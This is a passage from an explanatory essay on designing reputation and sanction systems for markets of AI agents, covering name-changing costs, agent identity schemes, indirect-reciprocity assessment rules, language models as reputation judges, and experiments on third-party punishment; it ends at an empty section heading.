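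Raising the price of a new name deters cheating only up to a point. If an agent occasionally handles a job on which it could gain 50 by cheating, no price will deter it, because it can keep its bad name and lose only 9. The market then has to limit the jobs an agent may handle or require a deposit.

The deposit may have to be large. Suppose an agent can steal everything entrusted to it, earns a 10 per cent fee for honest work, can start again for free, and bears a cost of 5 per cent on its deposit. Under Gatta and colleagues' formula, cheating is more profitable in the short run unless the deposit covers about 95 per cent of the entrusted funds. A smaller deposit is enough if the agent has a reputation worth keeping.

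In their model, a violator may also get off lightly without changing its name, because it keeps the length of its track record and its average score falls only gradually. If each new rating has a weight of 5 per cent, a rating of zero lowers a perfect score from 1 to 0.95. Showing only the average can hide the violation that later partners most need to know about, so a market should list proven violations separately.

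### Why newcomers start with low trust

If names are free, the only way to make taking a new one a disadvantage is to treat newcomers worse. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". When an established agent meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established agent sometimes defects. In a large market with δ = 0.9 and few errors, the established agent must defect in about 58 per cent of these meetings. This leaves newcomers worse off by 1.11 on average, which equals the K calculated above.

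Dues are wasteful because the newcomer loses 2 whenever its partner defects, while the partner gains only 1. The loss averages about 0.53 per agent over its life in the market, a small share of the 20 it would earn if everyone always cooperated. But all of the loss falls on the first trades, and honest newcomers bear it too.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large market where agents can change names freely and sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one in which newcomers transfer value to their established partners as dues. Newcomers have to be worse off than established agents by enough to deter cheating, and dues are the most efficient way to create that difference. A slow start with small trades is less efficient because the value the newcomer gives up goes to nobody. In practice, a slow start may still be preferable because it does not require established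 agents to practise cheating. Dues took milder forms on eBay, where new sellers might have to accept lower prices and new buyers might have to wait for their cheques to clear.

An entry fee avoids most of the waste if the market pays the money back out to its participants, but the right fee differs from one participant to the next. In an example by Friedman and Resnick, a wealthy participant cares only a hundredth as much about money as a poor one. With δ = 0.9, deterring the wealthy participant takes a fee of about 111. A poor participant gains only 10 from cooperation over its whole time in the market, so it stays out. A market where both large companies and individuals run AI agents would have the same problem.

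Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is an identifier that each person can obtain only once in each market. Cheating then has lasting consequences, and newcomers no longer need to pay dues. Participants can still stay anonymous if the issuer uses a blind signature, which works like an envelope lined with carbon paper:

1. The participant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside with their real name.
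2. The issuer checks that this person has never had an identifier for this market, and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the sheet.
3. The participant takes out the sheet and uses it as proof that the pseudonym is genuine.

The issuer knows who has an identifier but not which identifier each participant has. It could still guess by watching which new pseudonym appears just after a request, so participants should wait a random time before using theirs. Anyone may trade under an ordinary name instead, but others will defect against it, and in equilibrium nobody uses one.

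### Who holds the name when the agent is software

One identifier per person is a clear rule because people can't be copied. But an operator can run 50 copies of one AI agent, all with the same model and instructions. If each copy has its own identifier, the operator can cheat with one and keep trading with the other 49. The copies can also give each other good ratings. A sanction reaches the operator, who decides how the agents behave, only if the record links all 50 copies to that operator.

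Most current proposals give an agent a name that is hard to forge, but not necessarily one that is hard to replace. Many use decentralised identifiers, which the holder controls with a cryptographic key and without a central registry. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a blockchain-based market in which an agent creates its own identifier when it starts up and can trade immediately. Others can attach "negative credentials" to the identifier, which are signed statements that the agent misbehaved, and the agent can pledge its reputation as collateral. But if the agent can create another identifier for free, a negative credential harms it no more than losing its accumulated good reputation would. Likewise, reputation pledged as collateral is worth no more than what it takes to rebuild it.

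Requiring positive evidence makes it harder for an agent to escape its record by changing its name, because the new name starts with no evidence. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes building an agent's reputation from credentials issued by many different parties, so that others can audit where it came from. This works only if fake issuers are hard to create, since otherwise an operator can create 20 issuers as easily as 20 agents.

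Other projects aim to make identities easier to find and use across platforms. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (2025) extends Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents, by storing each agent's description on a public ledger. These descriptions could later support a reputation system based on past transactions. *TessIndex* (2026) gives persistent identities to agents, tools, skills and services, and ties an economic reputation to each. This could help partners locate a fault, for example when an honest agent delivers bad work because it used a defective tool.

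Gatta and colleagues distinguish protocol identity, a persistent entry in the system, from economic identity, a person or organisation that bears the consequences. The ERC-8004 registries on Ethereum provide only protocol identity.

A proposal by Ramil and Al Kafi (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, addresses this gap most directly. It identifies an agent in four ways:

- **Algorithmic fingerprint:** the architecture and origin of its model.
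- **Behavioural fingerprint:** its measured performance over time.
- **Cryptographic identity:** a decentralised identifier.
- **Delegation:** a cryptographic link from its actions to a human who is accountable for them.

Only delegation ties the agent to something that an operator cannot easily duplicate. Copies of an agent share its model and much of its behaviour, and an operator can easily create a new key. The fingerprints can support an investigation, for instance by suggesting that a supposed newcomer is an expelled agent under another name. But they are a poor basis for sanctions, because unrelated operators may run the same model, and a ban on the model would punish all of them. An operator may be able to get around delegation by paying other people to lend their names, in which case K in the earlier calculation is the price of a borrowed name.

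A designer also has to decide how widely a reputation should apply. *The Agent Economy* argues that it must be specific to a context, since an agent may be good at reviewing code and poor at creative writing. This makes sense for skill, but it weakens the sanction for dishonesty, because an agent that cheats on code reviews would keep its good name everywhere else. Friedman and Resnick point out that if several online support groups count as one arena, exclusion from one can mean exclusion from all.

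Finally, an agent's name can be sold. ERC-8004 represents each agent as a token that its owner can sell, and the agent's record goes with the token. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Tadelis in which the chance to sell a good name gives its owner a reason to behave well even just before leaving the market, when the threat of lost trade no longer works. But the buyer acquires a reputation it did not earn. Partners can allow for this if the record shows the date of the sale and which entries came before it.

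## How to judge what the record shows

Suppose agent 1 has cheated agent 2 and is on the public list of violators. A week later, agent 3 meets agent 1 and delivers nothing, which is the response that makes the list effective. But an observer who looks only at agent 3's action sees a failure to deliver, the same offense that put agent 1 on the list. Adding agent 3 to the list would punish it for enforcing the norm.

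Whether this happens depends on the assessment rule, which turns an observed action, and sometimes its context, into a good or bad reputation. Such rules are central to the theory of indirect reciprocity, in which an agent helps others because third parties will then help it. In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) argued that evolution can favour this kind of cooperation even if the same two individuals never meet again.

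Most of the theory uses the donation game, in which a donor can give up an amount c to give a recipient a larger benefit b, or refuse. A trade among the 101 agents amounts to two donations at once, with c = 1 and b = 2, plus a fixed payoff of 1 for each side.

### Four rules and three encounters

Four assessment rules dominate the literature. Under all of them, a donor gets a good reputation for helping a good recipient and a bad reputation for refusing. They differ in the reputation a donor gets after meeting a bad recipient.

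| Rule | Helps good recipient | Refuses good recipient | Helps bad recipient | Refuses bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | good | bad | good | bad |
| **Simple standing** | good | bad | good | good |
| **Shunning** | good | bad | bad | bad |
| **Stern judging** | good | bad | bad | good |

Three encounters are enough to tell the rules apart. Everyone starts with a good reputation.

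1. Agent 1 refuses to help agent 2.
2. Agent 3 refuses to help agent 1.
3. Agent 4 helps agent 1.

| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | bad | bad | good |
| **Simple standing** | bad | good | good |
| **Shunning** | bad | bad | bad |
| **Stern judging** | bad | good | bad |

If agent 5 meets agent 3 under image scoring or shunning, agent 5 refuses to help because agent 3 has a bad reputation, and then gets a bad reputation for refusing. One violation can therefore start a chain of refusals among agents that never broke the norm.

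### Why the action alone is not enough

Under image scoring, agents have no reason to sanction anyone. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) derive a simple test of whether agents have such a reason in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. If agents help good partners and refuse bad ones, a good reputation is worth exactly b under any of the four rules, because an agent is a recipient once, on average, before it next acts as a donor and gets a new reputation. Helping is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good reputation by more than c/b, which is one half in the example.

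Under image scoring, helping anyone, even a known violator, raises an agent's chance of being helped later from 0 to 1. Each agent therefore does best by helping everybody, but if all agents do this, violators lose nothing. Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, concluded that using image scoring would not be in an individual's interest. *A tale of two defectors* (2003) adds that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once agents make errors, whereas a standing rule can.

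Simple standing removes the problem because agent 3 keeps its good reputation when it refuses agent 1, and also keeps the resources that helping would have used. Stern judging also makes it an offence to help a violator, as Bendor and Swistak's conformity does, but under stern judging an offender can return to good standing with one correct action. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that this rule emerged from simulated evolution, and they attribute this to its lack of ambiguity and its prompt forgiveness.

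Shunning also passes the test, since helping a bad recipient gains nothing. But it fails because each agent with a bad reputation passes it on to about one donor per round, so bad reputations die out only through lucky mistakes. Suppose that 2 per cent of intended help fails, observers misjudge 2 per cent of actions, and all agents help good partners and refuse bad ones. Only about 34 per cent of agents then have a good reputation under shunning, compared with 96 per cent under simple standing or stern judging. Image scoring does just as badly if agents actually refuse bad partners.

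People do not consistently behave as the theory predicts. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* cites experiments in which people reward those who were generous to others, even though this strategy, known as image scoring, is unstable in theory. According to Glynatsi and colleagues, the evidence is mixed on whether people treat justified refusals as justified.

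### How the leading eight were found

In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for all the rules that keep cooperation stable. They let the verdict on a donor depend on the donor's action, the donor's reputation and the recipient's reputation. That makes eight situations, each judged good or bad, so there are 256 possible assessment rules. An agent's plan for when to help can depend on both reputations, which gives 16 possible plans. Ohtsuki and Iwasa checked all 4,096 combinations. Even with occasional errors, eight of them, now called the leading eight, sustain a high level of cooperation and prevent rare deviants from profiting.

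The eight have five verdicts in common and differ only in the other three.

| Donor and recipient | Donor helps | Donor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Good donor, good recipient** | good | bad |
| **Good donor, bad recipient** | either | good |
| **Bad donor, good recipient** | good | bad |
| **Bad donor, bad recipient** | either | either |

Three free verdicts give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. Simple standing and stern judging are the only two that ignore the donor's own reputation. Image scoring and shunning are not among the eight, because under both a good donor loses its reputation by refusing to help a bad recipient. In *The leading eight* (2006), Ohtsuki and Iwasa describe all eight as nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. A bad donor apologizes by helping a good recipient, which restores its standing (third row of the table).

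The search assumed that everybody accepts a single public verdict on each action. A deviant could change how it behaved, but not how others judged it. These assumptions are reasonable for a market with a central registry but poor for one in which each agent keeps its own notes.

### What happens when every observer judges alone

If two observers each misperceive 5 per cent of actions, independently of each other, exactly one is wrong in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5 per cent of cases. Each disagreement can lead to others if the assessment rule takes account of the recipient's reputation.

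Suppose observer A thinks agent 1 is good, observer B thinks it is bad, and both see agent 3 refuse to help it. Under stern judging, A decides that agent 3 wronged a good partner, while B decides that it rightly refused a bad one. If agent 3 had helped, the verdicts would be reversed and A and B would still disagree. Their disagreement about agent 1 therefore spreads to agent 3, and only a further mistake can cancel it. If both observers judge every agent once a round, they disagree about 9.5 per cent of agents after one round, 17 per cent after two, 33 per cent after five and 44 per cent after ten. The figure approaches 50 per cent, the rate expected if both judged by tossing coins.

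Under image scoring, the figure stays at 9.5 per cent because observers ignore the recipient's reputation. Under simple standing, it lies in between, because both observers approve of help and a disagreement about the recipient therefore spreads only when the donor refuses.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated this process for each of the leading eight rules. In one set of runs, a third of the population followed the rule, a third always helped, and a third, the defectors, never did. Observers saw 90 per cent of encounters and misperceived 5 per cent of what they saw. Followers of stern judging ended up with random opinions of everyone and considered half of the defectors good. Followers of simple standing considered 31 per cent of them good. Under both rules, defectors can earn a good reputation by refusing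 to help one another.

Hilbe and colleagues then let 50 agents copy whoever earned more, with b five times c. Simple standing, stern judging and two others of the eight rules made up less than 1 per cent of the population over time. Two more were in use for less than a third of the time, in a cycle with unconditional helpers and defectors. Followers of another rule survived but judged everyone bad and never helped. Only consistent standing did well, with an 89 per cent share. It differs from stern judging mainly in requiring two agents with bad reputations to help each other, which lets them regain good ones. Even so, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65 per cent.

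Other models support different rules for private judging. According to *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, it is crucial that a good donor keeps its standing when it helps a bad recipient, because cooperators otherwise lose their reputations through disagreements. Consistent standing lacks that feature. The choice of rule is therefore unsettled, although both models show that disagreement can do damage.

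Rating reputation on a finer scale than good or bad may help, because one misjudgement need not then turn a good agent into a bad one. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) studied such scales in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation*, the team proved that populations using any of four rules with such scales recover from initial disagreements more often and faster. An intermediate number of levels works best, since a scale can also be too fine.

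### What a shared verdict repairs, and what it costs

A public verdict stops disagreement from spreading even if it is wrong. If the registry lists an honest agent by mistake, everyone sees the same listing and knows that refusing to help that agent is justified. If 5 per cent of verdicts are wrong and there are no other errors, 95 per cent of agents have a good reputation under public stern judging, whereas reputations end up random under private stern judging.

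Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, modelled the source of the verdict as a panel of observers who each watch a different one of the agent's encounters. A strict panel declares the agent good only if all members judge it good, and a tolerant panel does so if at least one member does. With two members who each err 5 per cent of the time, a strict panel declares an honest agent bad in 9.75 per cent of cases and a violator good in 0.25 per cent. For a tolerant panel, the two figures are reversed.

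Whether a strict or a tolerant panel works better depends on the assessment rule. Strict panels produced the most cooperation under simple standing and stern judging, where the main task is to catch wilful defectors. Tolerant panels did best under image scoring and shunning, because they stop a single meeting with a bad agent from setting off a chain of refusals. With a suitable panel, even shunning supported about as much cooperation as stern judging. The best panel always had more than one member, but two were usually enough.

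Agents also have a reason to accept the public verdict once most others do. An agent that trusts its own judgement will sometimes refuse a partner that everybody else considers good, and lose its own reputation. Acceptance is harder to establish while few agents follow the panel. Under stern judging with a tolerant panel and b/c = 5, the first agents to follow it help many partners that don't help them back, and the majority often judges them bad for it. A designer can avoid this stage by connecting all agents to the registry from the start.

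When potential partners rely on a shared verdict, one mistake can make all of them refuse an honest agent. If 100 partners judge separately and each errs 5 per cent of the time, an honest agent can expect about five of them to refuse it, and it can trade with the rest. If they all rely on one verdict with the same error rate, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 100 refuse. The average number of wrongful refusals is the same, but when the shared verdict is wrong, no partner is left whose different experience might reveal the mistake.

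Errors also weaken the incentive to cooperate. For simple standing and stern judging, Glynatsi and colleagues show that cooperation is stable only if

b/c > 1/[(1−2μ)(1−e)(1−d)],

where μ is the share of wrong verdicts, e is the share of intended help that fails, and d is the share of refusals that observers mistake for help. At 5 per cent each, b must exceed 1.23c. If wrong verdicts are the only problem, the market of 101 agents, with b/c = 2, can tolerate them up to a rate of 25 per cent. This assumes that agents expect to go on trading indefinitely. The two rules have the same threshold, but deviating costs more on average under stern judging.

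### Missing reputations

A record can be incomplete in two ways, and *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) shows that they have different effects. In the first case, observers miss some actions, and the donor keeps its old reputation when they do. If observers see only one action in five, each action is one-fifth as likely to be judged, but each judgment lasts five times as long. The two effects cancel, so the conditions for cooperation don't change. Missing entries raised the threshold for δ in the earlier table because those agents might leave the market before the record showed what they had done, whereas Kim and Murase's agents never leave.

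In the second case, the reputation exists but partners sometimes can't look it up. For cooperation to be complete, agents must help partners whose reputation is unknown, so a violator suffers only when the lookup works. If that happens with probability a, the violator loses a × b on average, and cooperation requires b/c > 1/a. In the example market, lookups must succeed more than half the time.

Punishment can make up for failed lookups. Agents could refuse a known violator and also give up some of their own payoff to take 2 away from it. The violator would then lose 4 instead of 2 whenever partners can see its bad reputation, so lookups would need to succeed only a quarter of the time. This works if punishers give up less than 1 and an agent that doesn't punish loses its own good reputation. Kim and Murase find no loss of efficiency, because hardly anyone has a bad reputation when errors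 are rare. In the earlier work they contrast this with, reputations were inaccurate, and agents punished so often that the population was often worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

The advice to help unknown partners conflicts with the case for treating newcomers worse when new names are easy to get, unless the record shows whether a partner is unknown because a lookup failed or because its name is new. Without that distinction, a violator can escape its reputation by making itself hard to look up.

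### Groups of three or more

In a group, an agent may face good and bad partners at once. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which three agents can each pay 1 into a common pot, which is multiplied by R and shared equally. The most robust assessment rules all require an agent to contribute if both partners are good, and a good agent to withhold its contribution if exactly one of them is bad. This fixes 5 of the 12 possible verdicts. The other 7 can be either good or bad, which gives 128 rules, and all of them remain stable even when R is only 1.1.

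The strictness becomes a bigger drawback as the group grows. If 5 per cent of agents have a bad reputation, an agent meets at least one of them about 10 per cent of the time in a group of three and 37 per cent of the time in a group of ten. Wei and colleagues confirmed the pattern for four players, but applying it to a team of ten agents without a test would be risky.

Under 12 of the 128 rules, a group that starts with too few good reputations ends up stuck in a state where almost everyone has a bad reputation and nobody contributes. This happens when agents with bad reputations have little or no chance to recover, and observers wrongly call agents bad much more often than they wrongly call them good. When agents interact in pairs instead, occasional lucky mistakes are enough to restart cooperation.

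### Language models as judges

A market for AI agents may well use a language model to issue the verdicts. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models in that role. Each prompt described a donor that helped or refused a recipient, gave the model's earlier opinion of the recipient, and asked the model to assign the donor a new reputation, "good" or "bad". By varying names, wording and the kind of help, they produced 43,200 prompts, 10,800 for each of the four situations in the first table.

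Nearly all models judged behaviour towards good recipients as the leading eight do. The exception was Llama 2 7B, one of the oldest. Towards bad recipients they differed widely:

- Most approved of helping bad recipients and were divided about refusing them, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger versions tended to be closer to simple standing.
- Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B were between image scoring and shunning.
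- Llama 3.3 70B was the only one close to stern judging.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 had no consistent rule.

Nearly all models' verdicts also varied with the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, and varied even more with the situation.

Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 agents that all accept one model's verdicts and copy more successful agents, with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 and a 1 per cent error rate. With public reputations, agents helped in about 96 per cent of encounters under stern judging, 75 per cent under simple standing, 51 per cent under image scoring and 24 per cent under shunning. Under most of the language models, they helped in between 50 and 75 per cent. Small inconsistencies in a model's verdicts could affect cooperation a lot. GPT-4o's verdicts were close to simple standing, but it sometimes approved of refusing to help a good recipient, and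 cooperation under its verdicts was low.

The ranking changed when reputations were private. Llama 3.3 70B, the best judge in the public setting, produced almost no cooperation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was close to image scoring, produced a moderate amount in both settings. A designer therefore needs to know whether verdicts will be public before choosing a model as judge.

When Pires and colleagues told models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, the models' verdicts moved towards image scoring. This helps if reputations are private, but if they are public, it moves models away from the rules that support the most cooperation.

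Wei and colleagues found similar leniency when they asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the three-player game. Both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, whatever the partners' reputations. When the researchers explained the purpose of the rule, or the common features of the leading eight, the models approved more often of withholding from two bad partners. They still approved of withholding in only a minority of cases when just one partner was bad. Newer models have replaced most of the models in both studies, so a designer should repeat the test on the model that will do the judging. The four situations in the first table, with varied names and wording, are enough to start with.

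### What the designer has to fix

Simple standing and stern judging both assess a donor by its action and the recipient's reputation. The record should keep the reputation that the donor saw at the time, even if the registry later corrects it. Otherwise, if agent 3 refused to help agent 1 because of its bad reputation and agent 1 later won an appeal, agent 3 could be marked as a violator. Radzvilavicius and colleagues describe a similar rule for private reputations, in which the observer judges a donor by the donor's own view of the recipient. They warn that a donor could lie about that view to excuse a refusal, but a log of lookups would let reviewers catch the lie.

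It may also be worth keeping a short explanation beside the label. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language-model agents cooperated much less when binary signals with no agreed meaning replaced their free-text reports about one another. Even after the experimenters defined 1 as positive and 0 as negative, several models did worse than they had with text.

**Who issues the verdict.** If agents can share a registry, a public verdict by at least two observers works best in the models, with simple standing or stern judging as the rule. If they can't, stern judging is a poor choice, and a graded score or a rule closer to image scoring is safer. A language model acting as judge is better asked only whether the agent delivered what it promised. Ordinary code can then look up the partner's reputation and apply the table, so the language model's leniency towards violators doesn't affect the rule.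 All of this assumes that observers are honest, and dishonest ones require separate safeguards.

**How to correct a wrong verdict.** Under simple standing and stern judging, an agent with a bad reputation recovers as soon as it helps a good partner. An honest agent that the registry lists by mistake therefore loses only about one trade. But a real violator recovers just as quickly, so the penalty deters only violations that bring small gains. Slower recovery makes a good reputation more valuable, and Glynatsi and colleagues find that staying, one of the leading eight norms with slower recovery, remains stable over the widest range of error rates. Slower recovery also prolongs the harm from every mistake and, in groups, can leave the population stuck with bad reputations. A designer can make recovery take longer after larger violations, and offer an appeal to any agent whose exclusion would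 last longer than a few trades.

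## Whether observers will act on what they see

A correct verdict does not deter violations if other agents read it and still trade with the violator. The models in the last section assume that agents respond whenever it is in their interest. Experiments with people and with language models give some idea of how often and how strongly observers actually respond.

### What a response costs, and how many must respond

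What agent 3 gives up depends on the sanction and on what it expects agent 1 to do. With the payoffs of the example, there are three cases:

- Agent 3 expects agent 1 to cheat again. By defecting too, it earns 1 instead of 0, so the sanction is also self-defence.
- Agent 1 would deliver in full to a partner that did the same. If both defect instead, agent 3 earns 1 instead of 2.
- Agent 3 can pay to have agent 1 fined, but the two will never trade. The whole payment is a loss.

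Some partners may ignore the list. Let a be the share that defect against a listed violator, and suppose nothing the violator does later changes its listing. The violator then has no reason to deliver to partners that still trust it. It earns 1 from each partner that defects and 3 from each that doesn't, or 3 − 2a on average, while an honest agent earns 2. The listing therefore lowers its average payoff by 2a − 1 per trade, and cheating brings no net gain if δ/(1−δ) × (2a−1) ≥ 1.

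| Share of partners that respond (a) | Violator's loss per later trade | Further trades the agent must expect | Lowest δ that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 or less | none | no number is enough | none |

Even a perfect list is useless if half of the partners or fewer act on it. This is the same limit as for failed lookups in the last section, because a partner that ignores the record is as easy to exploit as one that can't read it. Ignoring the list hurts an agent, so some agents may learn to consult it. But self-defence gives an observer no reason to act against a violator it will never meet.

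### What bystanders did in the laboratory

The experiments in *Third-party punishment and social norms* isolate the case in which the observer gains nothing by acting. Fehr and Fischbacher had students in Zurich play anonymously for real money. An observer could assign "deduction points", each of which took 1 point from the observer and 3 from the target. The word "punish" never appeared in the instructions. Observers stated in advance what they would do in each possible situation, so there are data even on behaviour that rarely occurred.

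The first experiment used a dictator game. Player A had 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to player B, who had none. The observer had 50 points and could spend them to punish A. For every gift below 50, about 60 per cent of the 22 observers punished A, and they spent more the less A gave. When A gave nothing, they spent 14 points on average, which took 42 from A. That left A with 58 points, slightly more than the 50 A would have kept by giving half. The average gift was 24.5 per cent of A's points, not much more than the roughly 20 per cent typical of dictator games without punishment.

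In the second experiment, A and B played a prisoner's dilemma. Each had 10 points and could keep them or pass them all to the other player, in which case the experimenter tripled them. A player always earned 10 points more by keeping them, whatever the other did, but two cooperators earned 30 each and two defectors only 10 each. Of 24 observers, 11 punished a defector whose partner had cooperated, spending 7.3 points on average. Such a defector therefore lost either about 22 points or nothing, depending on the observer assigned at random. Only 5 observers punished when both players had defected, and they spent less.

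To compare victims with bystanders, Fehr and Fischbacher ran the same dilemma with 94 other students. In one version, players could punish their own partner. In the other, they could punish only a player from a different pair. Nobody could punish the partner of someone who could punish their own partner, which ruled out deals of the form "I punish yours and you punish mine". These are the average results, with the defector's net gain worked out from them:

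| | Victims | Bystanders, if the target's partner cooperated | Bystanders, if the target's partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share who punished a defector** | 66.7% | 58.7% | 32.6% |
| **Points spent on a defector** | 8.40 | 3.09 | 1.43 |
| **Points spent on a cooperator** | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| **Defector's extra loss from punishment** | 23.2 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| **Net gain from defecting** | −13.2 | +2.5 | +7.8 |

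Defection gained a player 10 points before punishment. Victims' sanctions were large enough to make it unprofitable, but a single bystander's were not. Bystanders were nearly as likely as victims to punish, at least when the target's partner had cooperated. The bigger difference was that bystanders spent less on punishment.

The dictator game gave the same result. For every 10 points a dictator withheld, victims deducted 13.6 points and bystanders 6.2. Thirty-nine per cent of bystanders never punished, compared with 26 per cent of victims.

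Bystanders also punished a defector less when the other player had defected too, which suggests that they were enforcing a norm of cooperating with those who cooperate. Their sanctions are therefore weakest where cooperation has already broken down. Bystanders who had cooperated in their own pair spent 3.65 points punishing a lone defector, and those who had defected spent 1.93, although this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, enforcement weakens further as violators become more common.

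### Whether a second bystander would be enough

If sanctions add up, two bystanders would take 15 points from a defector whose partner had cooperated, which is more than the 10 that defection gains. Two would also be enough in the dictator game, where they would take 12.4 points for every 10 withheld. But five bystanders would be needed if the defector's partner had defected too. Restoring cooperation among agents that mostly cheat therefore requires more observers than preserving it.

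The combined sanctions may be smaller than the sum of what each bystander would impose alone, because each can leave the sanctioning to the other. With two bystanders, defection becomes profitable again if each spends slightly over a third less on sanctions than it would alone. Psychologists call this tendency to leave action to others diffusion of responsibility. Some have used it to explain bystanders' reported inaction during the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which inspired much of the early research on bystanders.

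Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement* (2012), did not expect observers to punish much less because others could punish too. They cite earlier evidence that punishment rises with the number of observers, and argue that people who punish out of emotion are unlikely to cut back by as much as others add. In their own experiment, eight people at a time formed two groups of four. Each person had 25 tokens and could contribute to a fund that benefited only their own group. Each token spent on punishment removed two from the person punished.

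Average contributions were 11.1 tokens without punishment and 12.4 when people could punish members of their own group. They were 12.7 when one group could also punish the other, and about 14 when both groups could. The difference between 12.4 and 12.7 could easily be due to chance. The one-way version was also a weak test of outside punishment, because participants contributed without knowing which group would be able to punish the other.

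### Why bystanders punish

Why observers punish matters to a designer because each motive responds to different conditions. Carpenter and Matthews distinguish anger, which people feel when someone harms them, from indignation, which people feel when someone breaks a norm and which needs no reward. They also consider group reciprocity, in which each group punishes the other's free riders as a kind of exchange of favours, which would explain why contributions are higher when both groups can punish. They found evidence for both motives, but less punishment out of indignation than earlier studies had suggested.

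Experimental design may partly explain the difference. If observers can do nothing but punish, some will punish just to take part. The observers in Carpenter and Matthews's experiment also had their own contributions to make. Most AI agents in a market will have other work too, so that experiment is more relevant to them.

Punishment that looks like norm enforcement could come from envy. In the prisoner's dilemma with an outside observer, a lone defector had 55 points before punishment and the observer had 40, so the observer might have punished because they disliked being behind. But when both players defected, they had only 25 points each, less than the observer, and a fifth of observers still punished them. Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that theories based on unequal payoffs have difficulty explaining this. The motive matters in practice because an envious observer would also sanction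 honest agents that do well.

Observers can also gain a reputation for trustworthiness by punishing. In an experiment by Jordan and colleagues (2016), an observer could pay to punish someone who had refused to share. A new player, who knew whether the observer had punished, then decided how much money to entrust to them. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the observer chose how much to return. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) reports that the human players entrusted 62 per cent of their money to punishers and 45 per cent to observers who had not punished. Punishers were also more trustworthy, returning 45 per cent of what they received, compared with 37 per cent for non-punishers.

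By a rough calculation from these averages, an observer who punished kept an extra amount from the later exchange equal to about 15 per cent of the new player's money. If that player had $10, the extra would be about $1.50, so a $2 sanction would pay for itself only if at least two later partners knew of it. For this gain to motivate observers, a market has to record the sanctions they impose as well as the violations.

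Third-party punishment also occurs outside the student populations of rich countries. Carpenter and Matthews report that Henrich and colleagues (2006) found it in every small society they studied. The amount varied widely and was higher in societies that scored higher on a measure of altruism. Marlowe and colleagues (2008) found more of it in larger and more complex societies. It is therefore risky to apply the Zurich rates to any other population, of people or software.

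### Whether people do this outside the laboratory

Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, argued in 2012 that costly punishment is rare outside the laboratory. In an experiment, people can punish safely and anonymously. In ordinary life, a person who confronts a violator risks an argument or worse, and can often respond more safely by gossiping or keeping away. If Guala is right, the experiments show that people have a taste for punishing, but not that this taste keeps norms in force.

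Field evidence supports part of this criticism. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2014), in *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field*, studied real encounters in which people could punish a violator at their own expense or withhold help from the violator. They found clear evidence that strangers do both, but people punished at their own expense less when they could withhold help. In NYU Abu Dhabi's *The Unexpected Outcomes of Direct and Indirect Punishment*, Nikiforakis attributes this preference for withholding help to the risk that the violator will retaliate.

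Strangers also did not reward those who had punished at a loss to themselves, which seems to conflict with the trust that punishers earned in Jordan and colleagues' experiment. But in the experiment, the new player learned about the punishment and then had to decide whether to trust the punisher, whereas people who pass each other once may have little reason to take note of it. Reputation could therefore plausibly motivate observers when later partners can look up their records, but it is a weak motive otherwise.

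Molho, Tybur and colleagues, in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, collected reports of 1,507 violations from 257 people as they went about their lives. People chose between confrontation and gossip according to the context, so the rate of punishment measured in one situation is a poor guide to what the same people will do in another.

Sanctions can be effective even when they take little effort to impose. Cross and colleagues describe an experiment by Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) in which people in groups of four contributed to a common fund and changed groups every round. Contributions rose when people could send a note about a group member to that person's next partners. They were highest when those partners could also vote to exclude someone for a round, which required two votes.

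The partners voted partly because of harm done to others, but they were also protecting themselves, and they lost almost nothing by excluding a player. The experimenters doubled the fund for four players and multiplied it by 1.5 for three, so each point contributed still returned half a point to every member. Excluding someone who would have contributed nothing therefore left the others no worse off.

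Guala's criticism is therefore a serious objection to having observers pay to fine violators, but a weaker one to having them refuse to trade with violators. When the observer is an AI agent, a quiet refusal also gives the violator less reason to retaliate than a fine issued in the agent's name.

### Sanctions aimed at cooperators

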